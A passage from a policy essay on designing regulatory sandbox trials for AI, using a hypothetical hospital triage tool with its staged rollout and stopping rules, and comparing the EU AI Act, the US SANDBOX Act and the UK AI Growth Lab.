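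The ministry holds separate lotteries to choose five city hospitals, five town hospitals and two remote ones. An independent evaluator then adds four difficult sites: one with outdated record software, one with severe staff shortages, one with many patients who need an interpreter, and one with unusually many frail elderly patients. To estimate the national rate, the evaluator uses only the 12 lottery hospitals and weights each group by its share of the country's patients.

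| Stage | Sites | Effect on patients | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay and attack | Stored records and invented cases | None | The developer has fixed the faults that testers found |
| Shadow run, 90 days | All 16 hospitals | None, because nurses do not see the rankings | Misses of no more than 5% nationally and 10% at any one hospital |
| Limited live use, 100 days | 4 lottery hospitals | Nurses see the rankings on half the days, chosen at random | No unresolved pause, and no more misses than on days without the tool |
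| Wider live use | All 16 hospitals | Nurses see the rankings every day | The same limits, including at the hard sites |
| Expansion | 40 hospitals, then 120 | As above | The same software and staffing as in the trial |

The 5% limit is the rate at which nurses miss critical patients now. The shadow run includes only about 180 critical patients per hospital, so a tool with a true miss rate of 5% could easily miss 7% at one hospital by chance. The limit for a single hospital therefore has to be looser. With a 10% limit, if the tool were as good as the nurses everywhere, there would be less than a 5% chance that any of the 16 hospitals would fail.

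In the limited live stage, the tool ranks about 20,000 patients, of whom 400 are critical. Under the stopping rule, if any batch of 100 critical patients includes ten or more misses after the nurse's final decision, all four hospitals switch the tool off until the evaluator finds out why. They also switch it off after any death that the reviewing doctors attribute mainly to the ranking.

| True rate of misses | Chance of a pause in the first batch | Chance of a pause within four batches |
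|---|---|---|
| 5% (as good as nurses now) | 3% | 11% |
| 10% | 55% | 96% |
| 15% | 94% | Almost 100% |

The rule would interrupt a sound tool about one time in nine and would almost certainly catch one that doubled the miss rate. A limit of eight would catch a bad tool sooner but would interrupt a sound one more often. The ministry has to choose the limit before it sees any results, because afterwards everyone will know which limit suits them.

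The plan needs two extra tests. To find out whether nurses become careless, the evaluator includes wrong AI rankings in their training exercises in the first and sixth months and counts how many the nurses accept each time. To prepare for an outage, all 16 hospitals switch the tool off for an hour and rank patients by hand.

Some faults would remain hidden. The shadow run's 144,000 patients would probably include someone with a condition that affects one patient in 100,000, but the ministry couldn't tell from one case how often the tool misses it. The ministry should therefore keep publishing the number of cases the tool misses at each hospital after the expansion.

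### Cost, confidentiality and risk

The most obvious objection to such a trial is the time it takes. Reviewing the misses and the random sample would take about 400 hours of doctors' time if two doctors spent 15 minutes on each case, which is little for a national programme. Delaying the launch could do much more harm. The country has 240 critical patients a day, so a tool that cut misses from 5% to 4% would prevent about 880 misses a year, and a year of trials would forgo most of that benefit. But a tool that raised the rate to 8% would cause about 2,600 extra misses a year. If nobody would notice the problem for a year after a national launch, the trial prevents more misses on average than it causes whenever the chance of the worse outcome is above one in four. Such a trial would not make sense for a low-stakes tool, such as one that suggests menus in the hospital canteen.

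Firms may also choose not to join a sandbox. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, names attracting providers as one of three main challenges, along with the authorities' capacity and coordination. A regulator that offers only scrutiny will get few applicants, but it can also offer legal advice, protection from fines and faster approval. For dangerous products, a government can also require a trial before wider use, as it does with phase 3 trials for drugs.

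Confidentiality is harder to give up, because a firm that expects its mistakes to appear in the press may not report them. Aviation's partial solution is a scheme NASA has run since 1976, in which pilots and controllers report their own mistakes. NASA removes the identifying details and publishes the lessons, and the aviation regulator usually doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations they report promptly. An AI regulator could publish the fault, the conditions that caused it and its frequency, without the firm's name or code. Readers could still identify a firm that was the only one in its market, but the regulator could give that firm time to fix the fault before publishing.

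It seems unfair to test a doubtful product at hard sites such as understaffed hospitals, where patients already get worse care. In the plan above, however, these hospitals take part only in the shadow run until the tool has worked elsewhere. They would get the tool after a national launch anyway, probably with fewer people watching for mistakes. If the tool then fails at the hard sites, the ministry should leave them out of the expansion, even if the tool works well on average.

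### The EU's rules for AI sandboxes

Under the EU AI Act, systems that rank emergency patients are high-risk, so the tool in this example would be an obvious candidate for one of the Act's sandboxes. The Act's chapter *Measures in Support of Innovation*, which contains Articles 57 to 60, would apply, as would an implementing regulation that the Commission adopted on 10 November 2026.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), a draft, listed five criteria for admission: the need for a sandbox, the potential for regulatory learning, the public interest, the proposal's "maturity and economic viability", and innovation. The fourth would have favoured firms that were already doing well. The final regulation's recitals, reproduced in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), are less strict. Authorities may consider a proposal's maturity in light of their own capacity,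 and a new safety measure can count as innovation. Small firms get priority and normally pay nothing, which should bring in some that lack a large compliance department. But the criteria give no preference to difficult conditions or to products that are likely to fail.

Each participant and the authority agree on a sandbox plan covering objectives, conditions, timeframe and methodology, and the recitals add safeguards for managing risk. A plan for testing in real-world conditions must also state where the test will happen and which people it will cover. An authority could use the plan to require randomly chosen sites and a limit on misses, but the Act requires neither. A plan to test the ranking tool for a month at the country's best hospital could also meet the Act's formal requirements.

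The Act handles fines much as the aviation scheme handles penalties. If a firm follows its plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, authorities can't fine it for infringing the Act, but it remains liable for any damage it causes to others. Firms therefore have a reason to admit faults early, and injured patients can still claim compensation.

Authorities can suspend a test, temporarily or permanently, when no effective mitigation is possible, and must then inform the Commission's AI Office. An official who has worked with a firm for months has to decide whether its latest fix is effective, and the Act does not require the two sides to agree beforehand how many failures should stop the test.

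Exit reports may be the weakest part. The authority writes one for each project, but the Commission and the board of national authorities can read it only if the firm agrees, and the public can read it only if the firm and the authority both agree. A firm with good results has good reason to agree, so the published reports could describe mostly successes. Market regulators must also take the reports "positively into account" when they assess the product, although under the recitals, leaving a sandbox does not amount to approval.

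Annual reports may correct some of this. Each authority must report every year on its sandbox's results, including incidents and lessons, and publish the report or an abstract. An abstract could satisfy the law without describing any faults. A short list of every incident, without the firms' names, would be far more useful, and the existing rules would allow it.

Articles 59 and 60 come closer to good trial design, though each has a narrower scope. Article 59 lets sandbox projects in certain areas of public interest, such as health, reuse personal data collected for another purpose. The processing must not lead to decisions that affect the people concerned, so in practice the project is a shadow run. Authorities must publish a summary of the project's objectives and expected results, but they need not publish the actual results.

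Article 60 covers real-world tests of high-risk systems outside a sandbox. A test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more, and the firm must report serious incidents and tell the authority the final outcome. Staff must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's output, but a nurse who disregards a bad ranking can't undo the two hours a patient has already waited because of it. The article normally requires informed consent as well, which an unconscious patient can't give.

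Uneven enforcement could weaken all these rules. The European Parliamentary Research Service warns that some authorities may have more resources than others and that firms might seek out less stringent sandboxes. The implementing regulation's common criteria and templates should make that harder, but they can't make up for a shortage of staff at an authority.

### A later deadline and some non-binding principles

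Member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to open their sandboxes. In August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service, Ahern counted one working sandbox, in Spain, and five that governments were setting up, while 16 member states had not announced any plans. Governments were designing sandboxes without knowing the detailed rules, because the Commission published its draft only in December 2025 and adopted the final version three months after the original deadline.

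The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act, moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. The Commission proposed the law in November 2025, the Council adopted it on 29 June 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. It also lets the AI Office run a sandbox at EU level.

The same law postponed the rules for high-risk AI. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the EU diplomatic service's website, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside other products. A sandbox that opens on the last permitted day will have only four months before the first date. If a firm applied that day, waited the three months that the draft allowed for a decision and ran a six-month test, it would finish in May 2028, too late for its results to influence how regulators first apply the rules to stand-alone systems.

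On 4 December 2026, member states agreed common principles for regulatory sandboxes in general. The principles are a non-binding recommendation and do not change the AI Act's requirements. Europalov notes that the Commission's proposal was for areas that EU legislation doesn't yet cover. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees that proposal, made on 9 September, as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up and thinks it could help build a shared European culture of innovation.

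The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that the principles include procedures for suspending or ending experiments that fail or could cause harm. They also include guidance on collecting and analysing results, and encourage joint guidance on how to evaluate sandboxes. That joint guidance could recommend the features in the first table. The conditions for taking part can include an "exit strategy", meaning a plan for putting the product on the market, whereas an exit plan in the FCA's sandbox is for closing a test safely. A scheme meant to find failures needs both kinds of plan.

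### The SANDBOX Act

In the United States, by contrast, Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act on 10 September 2025 to free AI developers from federal rules that he considers outdated or inflexible. A company would apply to have such rules waived or modified, and the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy would coordinate the agencies' decisions (Akin Gump, *Chair Cruz Introduces “Sandbox” Bill/AI Framework*, 2025). Applicants would have to describe foreseeable risks and how they would reduce them, and report harmful incidents within 72 hours. Waivers would last two years, but a company could renew them for up to ten years in total.

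The Senate Commerce Committee's announcement, *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, describes the bill as simplifying regulation "while preserving accountability". Supporters quoted in the committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz’s AI Policy Framework* emphasise flexibility, economic growth and cooperation with regulators. The consumer group Public Citizen opposes the bill because it thinks the public would bear the risk while technology companies benefited. *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026) describes the bill as both a way to experiment with policy and part of a broader movement to remove constraints on AI.

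Suppose 20 companies get a waiver from a safety rule under the bill and report three injuries in two years. An agency can't tell whether the rule would have prevented those injuries unless it knows how many occur at similar companies that still follow the rule. It could find out by choosing at random among qualified applicants and collecting the same data from those not chosen. The bill doesn't require this, which is a serious gap in its design as an experiment. The regular reports to Congress that it provides for could still recommend changing or repealing a rule based on much weaker evidence.

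A ten-year waiver is also hard to call a trial. By the time it ends, millions of people might be using the product, and the company would have strong reasons to resist losing its exemption.

The bill is not law. In late May 2026, the latest action listed in wtfvote.us' *SANDBOX Act* (2025) was still the bill's referral to the Commerce Committee on the day Cruz introduced it. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

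### The UK's AI Growth Lab

The British government proposed something similar in October 2025. DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a call for evidence from the UK's technology department, describes an economy-wide sandbox that would oversee AI products "that current regulation hinders". The government would modify particular rules, with safeguards and careful monitoring. When announcing the plan, the government said firms would need a licence, and officials could stop a test and impose fines if a firm broke the terms or the risks became unacceptable.

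The Royal Statistical Society's *What the AI Growth Lab gets right* welcomes the idea, particularly the chance for different sectors to learn from one another. But the society thinks the main barriers to using AI are a lack of skills, poor data, and the difficulty of matching data to what AI can do, and that the Lab would not address them. This criticism also applies to safety, because relaxing a rule will not make the ranking tool work in a hospital with messy records.

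The Lab does not appear to exist yet. On 26 March 2026 the government told the House of Lords that responses to the call for evidence would inform legislation it intended to introduce (debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who supports the Lab, replied that it would need an Act of Parliament. In a written answer of 5 June, a minister still described what the Lab "would be" (UK Parliament, 2026). The government could therefore still write the missing features into the law.

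### Required, optional or absent

In the table, "optional" means that officials could require the feature under existing rules, and "undecided" means that the British government has not announced a decision.

| Feature | EU AI Act | SANDBOX Act (bill) | AI Growth Lab (proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of sites | Optional; a real-world testing plan must only state the place and population | Absent | Undecided |
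| Deliberately hard sites | Optional | Absent | Undecided |
| Failure criteria fixed in advance | Optional; the plan must state objectives and methodology | Absent; applicants list foreseeable risks | Undecided |
| Independent measurement | Optional | Absent | Undecided; the government promises careful monitoring |
| Shadow run | Required in effect for projects that reuse personal data under Article 59; otherwise optional | Absent | Undecided |
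| Limit on exposure | Time limit required; limit on numbers optional | Two-year limit, renewable up to ten years | Undecided |
| Stopping rule fixed in advance | Optional; authorities have a general power to suspend | Absent | Undecided; officials could stop a test |
| Published negative results | Optional in exit reports; public annual reports or abstracts required | Reports to Congress required | Undecided |
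| Monitoring after the trial | Required for high-risk systems under another part of the Act | Absent | Undecided |
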